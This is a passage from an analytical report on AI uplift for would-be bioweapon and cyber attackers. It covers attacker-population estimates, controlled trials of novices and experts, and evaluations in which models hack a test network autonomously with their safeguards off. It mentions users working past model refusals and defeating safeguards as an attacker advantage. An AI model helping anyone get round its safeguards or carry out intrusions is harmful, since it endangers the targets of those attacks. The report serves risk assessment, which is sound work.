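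With the survey's factor of 11, there would be about 12 capable graduates for each capable biologist. The rough check implies a factor of 650, which would mean five capable biologists for each capable graduate. Righetti warns that the check is highly uncertain and gives it little weight, but the survey is uncertain too, since its answers on laboratory success spanned several orders of magnitude.

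Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with a virus outside their own field, while others thought most novices could manage with online courses and published instructions. The first group points to skills that people learn only by practice, and to students who need months to carry out a procedure even under supervision. The second group replies that many of the standard examples of such skills date from the 1980s and 1990s, that procedures have since become simpler, and that talent varies so much that some beginners learn very quickly. Both groups draw mainly on their own experience of teaching and laboratory work, which involves people who chose biology and had colleagues to ask.

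A later exercise partly tested this kind of judgement. The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial with 153 novices. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of the novices with internet access but no AI would finish three core laboratory tasks within eight weeks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12%, and the true figure was 6.6%. Superforecasters came closest with 8%, while virologists, who know the work best, predicted 30%. With only 17 virologists in the sample, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but it is a reason to be cautious when modellers rely on specialists to estimate novice skill.

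The trial doesn't confirm Righetti's 1% estimate, but a 6.6% success rate on its three tasks is compatible with a much lower rate on the whole job. The tasks covered only part of that job, the organisers supplied all the materials, and participants had to stop after eight weeks.

A model can also assume a shape for the whole distribution instead of dividing people into groups. Sandberg and Nelson did this in a 2020 model of biological attacks, according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026). They assumed that attackers and events follow a power law, and found that making several steps of an attack easier raises the chance of success in much the same way as removing steps. This approach avoids drawing arbitrary lines between graduates and doctors. But its results depend on the steepness of the curve, as Righetti's depend on the success rates in the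 table, and there is even less evidence for the steepness than for those rates.

### Persistence as part of skill

Righetti's 1% estimate for graduates accounts for persistence. He estimates that of those who put in at least one month, 32% would last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years, so the number still trying halves each time the duration doubles.

The evidence on how long plots last is thin but comes from several sources. Rose Hadshar, who did some of the analysis for the report, examined 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and 14 lone-actor plots, mostly with explosives. At least 23% of the first set and 7% of the second lasted a year. Many of these plots ended in arrest, and some of the plotters would otherwise have continued for longer. However, plots dropped after a few weeks rarely get into a database, so the figures could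 also be too high. The surveyed experts and superforecasters put the share lasting a year at between 5% and 8%. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses, while acknowledging that these are very different from terrorism.

Combined with the survey's estimates of success after three, six and twelve months, the persistence figures roughly reproduce the 1%:

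| How long they keep trying | Share of those who start | Chance of success | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13 points |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28 points |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56 points |
| All | 100% | | 0.97% |

In this rounded version, the 8% who last a year account for 58% of the successes, close to the 63% in Righetti's original calculation. In the original, people who last at least six months account for 85% of the successes.

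His ranges for persistence are wide, from 2% to 30% for lasting a year. With the same skill in biology, graduates' overall success would fall to about 0.4% at the low end of every range and rise to about 2.6% at the high end. He also assumes that all three groups are equally persistent. Biologists may well persist longer because they have better reason to expect success, which would make the gap between the groups larger than the degrees alone suggest.

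Righetti uses an invented example to show why persistence matters for AI's effect. Ten people are willing to spend one month on a project, and two of them would spend three. One month allows one attempt, with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow enough attempts for a 50% chance. The expected number of successes is 1.8. If AI lets everyone fit three months of attempts into one, each of the ten has a 50% chance and the expected number rises to five, even though nobody is willing to work for longer than before. The whole increase comes from the eight people who would stop after one month.

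### Practical obstacles after the laboratory

There are no direct data on how often people with the laboratory skills would also manage to get supplies without arousing suspicion, set up a workspace and avoid the police. Righetti therefore estimates a range based on other kinds of plots.

A University of Maryland database records 82 cases of individuals trying to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, of whom 21 (26%) succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological weapons, 10 of 48 succeeded. These rates are probably too high, because a success is easier to notice than an abandoned attempt. Of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War, only two injured the target. By contrast, 18 of 23 elaborate, high-value heists succeeded, though the thieves had more resources than a lone terrorist and the list may favour successes. If the practical side is treated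 as four separate obstacles, each with a 30% chance of failure, the overall chance of success is about 24%.

From this, Righetti estimates a rate of roughly 20% for novices in general. But the model needs the rate for novices who have already succeeded in the laboratory, which should be higher because success at one step predicts success at the next. It should be much higher if laboratory success comes mostly from ability, but stay near 20% if it comes mostly from luck, because luck at one step doesn't carry over to the next.

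To keep the model simple, Righetti adjusts by judgement instead of including a formal correlation. The text of his report raises the novices' rate to 50%, but the accompanying table has 26% and the summary table has 33%. His counts of capable people in the two less educated groups fit the 50% figure, while his overall total of 89,000 capable people is closer to what 26% would give. Using 50% instead of 26% roughly doubles the number of capable graduates, from 52,000 to 100,000. That difference is still small compared with his range for the total, 23,000 to 405,000.

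He gives biologists 65% partly because a working scientist can offer a plausible reason for buying laboratory supplies and a novice cannot. AI might help a novice invent a cover story, but it can't easily give them a university post to back it up.

### Who would try

The evidence is weakest for intent. Righetti defines intent as putting at least a month of effort into making a virus as a weapon, and measures it in attempts per million people a year. One approach is to look at past cases of chemical and biological terrorism and judge which of the people involved would have tried to start an epidemic if they could. About two cases among graduates in 30 years seem to fit, which he converts to 0.01 per million. Another approach assumes that such attempts are as common as publicly known assassination attempts on US presidents, which gives about 0.1. A third multiplies the number of people with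 relevant extreme beliefs by the share of extremists who act on them, which gives between 0.00002 and 0.01. The surveyed experts and superforecasters gave answers of up to 100 per million, though Righetti suspects that some of them misread the question.

The highest of these estimates is five million times the lowest. Righetti treats the belief-based figure as a lower bound and the survey figure as an upper bound, and estimates 0.03 per million for graduates. His range around that number is a factor of 100.

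Public records are a poor guide partly because American police forces don't have to report plots that they stop early. About eight incidents involving one well-known poison have become public in the US this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a long-run average may be wrong for any particular decade. For example, jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s.

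The biologists' rate is ten times the graduates'. Righetti's interviewees said this is because people who work with viruses are more aware that such an attack is possible, and because people who expect to succeed are more likely to start. People usually won't start a project if they think it will take a year and have a 1% chance of working, but they might if they think it will take three months and have a 20% chance. The best-known case is Bruce Ivins, a government scientist who worked on anthrax and was suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters. The survey respondents also rated biologists as far more likely to try than anyone else. Neither is strong evidence, since Ivins is only one case and the respondents had no more data than Righetti did.

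This tenfold difference changes which group is larger. Righetti's central figures give 2.7 capable graduates for each capable biologist, or about five with the higher rate for practical success. Once intent is included, biologists outnumber graduates among capable attackers by at least two to one and make up between 60% and 75% of the total. If graduates were as willing as biologists, they would be the majority. Schneier's argument about professional conscience would raise the graduates' share further, since it implies that trained people are less willing to attack than untrained people with the same abilities.

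Righetti leaves a formal link between skill and intent to later work, so he also relies on judgement when he doubles graduates' intent in his AI scenario.

### The figure of 30,000

Writers on AI and biological weapons often cite an older, much simpler estimate that 30,000 people in the world could already make a dangerous virus, and sometimes add that these people could make new ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the figure to "experts", but it comes from one expert, Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at MIT.

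The calculation is in Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. American universities had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology over the previous 20 years. At least three times as many scientists in neighbouring fields had similar skills, bringing the total to 10,000. The US trains about a third of such scientists, so the worldwide total is 30,000. The paper gives this as "perhaps 30,000", but its opening list of key points gives only "more than 1,000". In the Asterisk interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt gave the figure as "at least 30,000".

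A year before the Geneva paper, he had reached a different number by a different method in testimony to the US Congress, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (2021). He started from more than two million people who had earned doctorates in the life sciences or bioengineering over 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had the right kind of laboratory training and that one in twenty of those was skilled enough, which left just over 5,000. He meant these assumptions to be cautious. Changing both fractions to one in ten would have given 20,000, and the testimony doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

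The 30,000 are people with doctorates who could follow the most straightforward published instructions for assembling a known virus. The figure leaves out technicians and students, who may be about as numerous, according to the 2021 testimony. It doesn't assume that anyone counted could design something new. Esvelt stressed that in 2022 no publicly known virus was likely to cause a new pandemic, so even these 30,000 could not simply start one. The figure also doesn't measure intent. The Geneva paper separately suggests that more than 1,000 "zealots" would want such a weapon in order to use it, most of them incapable of original research.

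Some virologists think the number is too high even for the group it is meant to count. Angela Rasmussen, whom Righetti quotes, replied in 2022 that there are thousands of virologists but far fewer with these skills. She had spent half her doctorate trying to get a single virus to work.

Righetti's central figures also give about 30,000 biologists who could succeed in the laboratory (20% of 150,000). This match gives the number only limited support, because the two estimates count different groups. Esvelt counted only people he thought already had the skills, while Righetti counted a wider group, excluded those without enough money, and allowed the rest time to practise. The estimates also aren't independent, because Righetti used Esvelt's claim about the American share of virologists as one of his guides for scaling up to the world. Righetti's model also includes another 300,000 people without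 doctorates who could do the laboratory work, a group that Esvelt's figure leaves out. Using 30,000 as the number of capable people today when estimating how many novices AI would add therefore means starting from a baseline about a tenth the size of Righetti's.

### Counting hackers

Degree statistics are little help in estimating the number of people who could carry out cyberattacks, because many capable hackers never studied computer security and most people who did study it work in defence. Murray and colleagues, from the research organisation SaferAI and other institutions, therefore start with types of attack and estimate how many actors are involved in each. Their nine scenarios include ransomware run by a group at level OC3 of the operational capacity scale and an attempt by an OC4 organisation to disrupt infrastructure. They base their estimates on threat intelligence (what security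 companies and agencies learn from tracking attackers), case histories and a review by one specialist.

This estimates how many attackers commit a particular crime, not how many people have a particular skill. An "actor" may be a lone amateur or an organisation with a hundred staff, and the same gang might appear in two scenarios. More importantly, the count includes only people who are both able and willing to attack. That is enough to estimate the harm existing attackers do, but it doesn't show how many people would like to run a ransomware operation and lack the skill, who are the people AI would bring in.

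The records also over-represent successful attacks, because these are easier to notice than failed ones. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts, of which 10 succeed, and investigators learn of half the successes and 1% of the failures. They will know of about six attempts, five of them successful. They would therefore underestimate the number of attempts and put the success rate above 80% instead of 10%.

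The two errors largely cancel when the investigators estimate present harm, leaving them wrong by only a factor of two, but they don't cancel when estimating uplift. If attackers succeed 85% of the time, as the records suggest, AI could raise their successes by at most 18%. If they actually succeed 10% of the time, they could do ten times as much damage with the same number of attempts. A modeller who relied on the records would conclude that AI had little to offer this group.

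The baseline in these models is meant to represent attackers who make little or no use of AI, so the age of the data also matters. Recent threat intelligence increasingly describes attackers who do use AI, while older data reflect different defences and fewer criminals. Using either introduces an error, and the error grows as AI use spreads.

Asking specialists fills only some of the gaps. Murray and colleagues also had language models simulate experts to get estimates for all nine scenarios. The models' probability estimates were close to those of the human panel. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, differed more from the panel's and often showed a much smaller increase from AI. The true values aren't known, so it isn't possible to tell which set of estimates was better.

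Direct measures of hacking skill would help. Data from bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting software flaws, could show how many people find a serious flaw in a year and how unevenly the finds are spread. Criminal forums could show how many members write tools and how many only buy them. Both sources would miss people who keep their work secret, including most of those who work for states, and forum members may claim skills they don't have. But even a biased measure would give a rough idea of how quickly the number of capable people falls as the work gets harder, which modellers need to estimate how many people fall just short of the skill an attack requires.

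Hacking competitions come closest to being used to estimate how many people have which skills. Cybench, one of the two sets of test problems behind the SaferAI estimates, takes its problems from competitions and grades each by how long the fastest human team needed to solve it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop where specialists used these grades to estimate how much AI would help a cybercrime group that started with a 25% chance of developing and deploying its malware successfully. Seven of the twenty invited specialists answered every question. The fastest team's time measures how hard a problem is for the best competitors. The share of all teams that solved it would be more useful here, because it would show how many people are at each skill level.

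## Controlled trials: who gains most from AI

To find out who gains most from AI, researchers can sort a trial's volunteers by skill and then randomly give half of each group access to it. Because chance decides who gets the AI, the two halves of a group should be about equally talented and patient, so any gap between their success rates comes from the AI or from luck. With two skill groups there are four success rates, and the quantity of interest is a difference between two differences:

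(novices with AI − novices without AI) − (experts with AI − experts without AI)

A positive result means that novices gained more percentage points.

All four rates have sampling error, so this number is hard to estimate. Detecting a difference between two groups' gains takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall gain of the same size. Researchers also can't randomise skill, so if the novices in a trial happen to use chatbots more than the experts do, they may gain more for that reason alone. Most published trials avoid these difficulties by recruiting only novices, so they measure only two of the four rates.

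### Hacking trials

RAND ran the trial that comes closest to the full design, for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, including three attack chains that each covered a whole operation. The challenges involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half the participants could use the leading chatbots of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The trial focused on lower-skilled attackers, so even those in the upper tier, the "technical participants", were less skilled than expert hackers, though some had a background in cybersecurity.

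Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. The gains of 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants came from the easiest chain. Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as their peers without it. These results suggest that novices gained more, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance.

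By a rough calculation, 157 participants were too few to establish whether one tier gained more than the other. If the tiers were equal in size and everyone attempted the easiest chain, each of the four success rates would come from about 39 people. With completion rates of around 30%, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way for one tier's gain and about 29 points for the difference between the two gains. The observed difference was 13 points. A trial would need about 1,560 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size.

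Another weakness of the speed figures is that they compare only people who finished, and AI affects who finishes. If AI helps some weaker participants finish, the finishers who had AI are a less able group than the finishers who didn't, and the comparison understates how much AI speeds up a given person.

Novices gained most on the first questions in the chains. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started and carry on. "Execution" uplift, by contrast, would be a boost at every step.

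The two kinds lead to very different predictions for longer attacks. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of getting past the first step and an 80% chance at each later one. On a five-step attack, the novice succeeds 8% of the time. Doubling the chance at the first step raises that to 16%, and so does improving the chance at every step by 15%, so a trial that recorded only completions would show the same result for both. On a ten-step attack, the novice initially succeeds 2.7% of the time. Doubling the chance at the first step raises that to 5.4%, while the improvement at every step raises it to 10.9%, about four times the initial rate.

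If the gain in 2025 came mostly from helping people get started, chatbots brought more people into the early stages of an attack without making them much better at the later ones. That could still matter, because most people who start something difficult soon give up. RAND therefore advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

Safeguards also limited how much AI helped the participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured the help people get from public models, so an attacker with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

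*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, focused on the least skilled attackers, known as script kiddies. In it, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple hacking tasks. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average than those with only the internet (95% range 0.16 to 1.71). They did better on seven of the eight tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant in a second analysis that compared results task by task.

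Among participants who did tasks both with and without AI, the weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the best when they used AI. This suggests that AI narrows differences in skill even among novices. But people who do badly partly through bad luck tend to do better the next time even without AI, and the best performers had fewer steps left to complete.

### Biology in the laboratory

The largest trial in a physical laboratory is the Active Site trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched off. Both groups came in four hours a day, five days a week,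 for eight weeks. Most forecasters had overestimated the internet-only group's success rate.

Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to choose materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. Three core tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that doctors use in gene therapy.

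Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show whether AI lowered the success rate or raised it substantially. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate, or from 1.6% to 17%. This range includes the gain of 10 percentage points that Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, assumes in his risk scenario. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

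The groups differed more in their intermediate results. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks put the gain on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because the researchers turned to the pooled model only after low completion rates had undermined their original plan. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the hacking trial. Novices with AI started more tasks and got further, but didn't finish more often.

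The researchers also looked for levelling by checking whether the gain from AI in the cell-growing task depended on a participant's reasoning ability, earlier experience of biology or familiarity with chatbots, and found no sign that it did. A better score on a nonverbal reasoning test went with nearly double the odds of success in both groups, although the link was not statistically significant in the AI group. There is therefore no indication that AI made talent matter less, but the participants were all beginners, and a sample this small would have revealed only very large differences.

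An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory compared people using both OpenAI's o1 model and the internet with people using the internet alone, but it was too small to produce statistically significant results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports the pilot, recommends that researchers focus more on observing how people use AI at the bench and less on reaching statistical significance.

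### Biology on a computer

Novices gained much more on written problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Chatbots from mid-2025 raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%.

The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio and overstates the gain. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI, an increase of 12 percentage points. The evidence is also weaker than the number of questions suggests. Ten participants without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, switching between AI and no AI from task to task in a fixed order. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one task each.

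The gains were large enough for novices with AI to outscore experts on some tests. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, while experts scored 31%. In molecular biology, experts scored 33%, still ahead of novices with AI at 25%.

But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Their scores help show how well a novice can do with AI, but not how much AI would have helped an expert. With AI, the experts might have moved ahead again, or they might have scored the same as the novices because both groups were passing on the model's answers. The study can't distinguish these outcomes, which have opposite implications for who gains most.

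The second possibility is realistic because the best model alone usually outscored the novices who were using it. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, almost twice the assisted novices' score. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred to the models more tended to do better. A trial like this measures how well people use a chatbot as well as the chatbot's ability, so its result can change when people learn to defer more.

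### Why the written tests and the laboratory disagree

The most obvious explanation for the difference between the laboratory trial and the written tests is that the work is different. Better AI doesn't explain it, because both used models of about the same age. A written question only requires the right answer, but laboratory work also requires steady hands, clean technique and the ability to see whether cells are healthy, and one mistake can set people back days. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI also became less convinced that it was useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

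The questions also help novices. Specialists write them in technical language and include the relevant details, so a novice can paste the whole question into a chatbot. At the bench, a novice has to notice a problem, describe it, and know what to ask next. In the DNA task, the models often recommended wrong sequences or materials, and participants couldn't catch the errors. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Two-fifths of its members never uploaded a picture of their work.

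One of the computer tasks shows that the gain from AI depends on what people already have. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the published paper describing the method they needed. People without AI then scored 58% and people with it 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Much of AI's help elsewhere seems to have been in finding the right source. This explanation is tentative because an omitted section of the instructions and some model refusals also affected the task.

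Some researchers think the laboratory result will not last. In a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a later analysis, according to which people overrate the difficulty of hands-on skills and newer models can guide a user accurately through making a live virus. But accurate guidance is only part of what the novices in the trial lacked. The best available estimate for 2025 chatbots in laboratory work is still 1.4-fold, and there will be no comparable estimate for the models of late 2026 until someone repeats the trial with them and new volunteers.

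### The missing evidence on experts

Few trials have measured how much AI helps experts in dangerous fields. One of the few to cover both experts and students was OpenAI's own test of GPT-4, published in 2024, in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now very old.

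Reviewers have mostly relied on argument where trial evidence is missing. Chan and colleagues expect AI to give specialists speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting more than new abilities, and expect experts in neighbouring fields to use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. They also suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, people in the middle of the skill range would gain the most, and no large biology trial has studied that group.

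The best data on skilled hackers come from a competition. In November 2025 the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box ran a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges, which 958 human teams and 120 teams directing AI agents attempted. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares the two kinds of team at several ranks:

| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams, relative to human teams | How much faster AI teams solved a challenge |
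|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

AI helped the weaker teams most in the number of challenges solved, but it sped up the strongest teams most, making them about four times as fast. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

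Both patterns could matter for expected harm. A novice who can solve a new kind of challenge has a better chance of success per attempt. An expert who works four times as fast can make more attempts in a year, perhaps up to four times as many if the hacking itself is what takes the time. Trials that record only whether people finish a set task will capture the novice's gain but not the expert's increase in speed.

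The contest was not a controlled trial, because teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have been more or less able than the rest. Sorting teams by their final rank makes this problem worse, because AI helped determine the rank. If the top 5% means the top 5% of each group, the last row compares about six AI teams with 48 human ones. The company also sells cybersecurity training, and its report advises employers to invest in such training.

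The 3.2 is an average of the ratios on each challenge, so hard challenges that few human teams solved can raise it. On the easiest challenges, 43% of AI teams and 19% of human teams succeeded, a gap of 24 percentage points. At the next level of difficulty, 20% and 6% did, a larger ratio but a gap of only 14 points. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI team.

### Evidence from ordinary work

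RAND compares its result with the "skill-levelling" found in ordinary jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied about 5,000 customer-support staff whose employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, staff resolved about 14% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced improved by about a third and the most experienced hardly at all, apparently because the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 to some management consultants at random. GPT-4 raised the quality of work by 43% among consultants who had scored below average beforehand and by 17% among the rest.

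Other studies found the reverse. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners whose businesses were already doing well did better with it, and those who had been struggling did worse. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong. Those with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

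A plausible explanation for these differing results is that some users had to check the AI's work more than others. The support staff could send a suggested reply almost unchanged, but a business owner has to decide which suggestions suit the business, and one with poor judgement might choose badly. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) makes a similar distinction for research. AI opens some tasks to more people by reducing the skill needed. In others, such as those in theoretical physics, AI can explore possible solutions but a specialist still has to judge them, so fewer people benefit.

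Dangerous work contains both kinds of task. Running a known exploit against an unpatched system is like sending the suggested reply, because the attacker soon sees whether it worked. Growing a virus is closer to running the business, because the feedback is slow and a beginner can't tell good advice from bad. If this explanation is right, levelling should be strongest where results are quick and easy to check, which fits the contrast between the hacking tasks and the laboratory. It would also mean that levelling could spread to more tasks as models become more reliable, because there would be fewer errors for an expert to catch.

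### Newer models working alone

All of these trials tested models from 2025 or earlier, mostly as chatbots, and hacking with AI has since advanced. In April 2026, RAND's researchers gave the challenges from their own trial to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. These included the chains that almost none of the human participants had finished in eight hours with a chatbot's help. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

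This work makes the original estimates of uplift obsolete for these tasks, although it was not another randomised trial, since no novices took part. Technical users and novices who can install the program should now finish nearly every time. On the hard chains, where both tiers had started near zero, both would gain close to 100 percentage points. On the easiest chain, novices would gain more only if they had started lower. The 13-point gap between the tiers reflected the chatbots of 2025 and how people used them.

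In December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a much harder test, a simulated network called Zero Energy that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI planted no weak route for models to find. It also followed many standard defensive practices and had outside specialists review the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

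GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median time and cost as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

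Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, similar to that of an intruder with a foothold, though the models had no passwords or other login details. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. The institute nevertheless regards the result as a lower bound on the models' ability.

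A user's hacking skill would hardly matter for the part of an attack that the test covered, because the models needed only a high-level goal, which a novice could supply as well as an expert. The median cost would even fit OC1, the amateur level of the operational capacity scale, which allows $1,000 and several days. But an OC1 attacker starts with no access, and these models had some. The test did not cover getting in from outside, staying hidden from people who are looking, or turning access into money or damage, and skilled attackers may still do all of these better. AISI plans to test two starting points to separate breaking in from moving around once inside.

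The ability to get access to less restricted AI, or to get around its safeguards, may also become a more important advantage. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help, and gives a more permissive version to security professionals it has approved. An attacker who wants the performance AISI measured must get approved access or defeat the safeguards. Someone with a real security job is better placed to get access, and someone skilled at manipulating AI systems is better placed to defeat the safeguards, and neither needs to be good at breaking into networks.

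Human experts may still be necessary for the hardest tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, reports how well two models found unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. A novice relying on the model would have failed at those too, while an expert might have used it to get further than either could alone. Researchers have mostly not run the trial that would test this, which would give the model to some experts and withhold it from others.

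### Limits of trials with volunteers

Volunteers in a trial have some advantages over real attackers and some disadvantages. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, supplied the laboratory and materials, and forbade them to study the tasks at home. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials without being noticed, but could also work at night, ask an accomplice, or take a year. Twenty-five of the 153 volunteers dropped out or missed too many sessions, and were counted as failures. Some would-be attackers would also give up, but the most dangerous ones wouldn't. Attackers can also look for an easier target if the first is too hard, while volunteers have to keep working on their assigned task.

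The skill groups in these trials are coarse. Half of Active Site's "novices" were studying a biological science. Zhang and colleagues counted people as novices if they had little experience of complex biological experiments, but some of them had worked on testing or prompting AI models and were presumably better than average at using one. RAND's technical tier included people with and without a cybersecurity background. An average over such a group can hide a large gain for the few members who were almost able to do the task already. Testing everyone's skill beforehand and plotting each person's result against their score would show more than comparing two bands, and wouldn't require more people.

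The hardest problem is that success at the most dangerous tasks is rare. Trials can detect very large gains with few participants. If AI raised success from 1% to 11%, a trial with about 85 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, each group would need about 2,300 people, and for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, about 23,500. The Active Site volunteers spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory. Running the same eight-week trial with the 4,600 people needed to detect a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 680,000 hours. Yet even a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% could matter a great deal if enough people were trying.

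Researchers therefore choose easier tasks or count the steps people complete, as Hong and colleagues did. That produces enough successes to analyse, but researchers must then use the results to estimate how people would do in a whole attack. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps. The exception was the last step of assembling the DNA, which people had to complete to finish the core sequence.

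## What observed attacks show about attackers' skill

Unlike volunteers in a trial, real attackers choose to attack, so records of what they do with AI could show which skill levels it is affecting. If AI is enabling more people to attack, the records should contain more attackers, more first-time offenders and more attacks of familiar types, mostly against weak targets. If AI is extending what the most capable groups can do, those groups should be using new techniques or breaking into systems that nobody could break into before. A third possibility is that the attackers are the same people as before and AI has made them faster.

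| What to look for | Wider pool | Same attackers, working faster | Higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Rises | Steady | Steady |
| Share who are first-time offenders | Rises | Steady | Steady |
| Attacks of familiar types | More | More | Little change |
| New techniques, harder targets | Few | Few | More |

A rise in familiar attacks could therefore come from newcomers, experienced attackers, or both. To tell them apart, investigators need to know who the attackers are and what they could do before they had AI. Most of the public evidence comes from threat-intelligence reports by AI and security companies, which describe attacks much better than they describe the attackers.

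### Beginners with a ready-made tool

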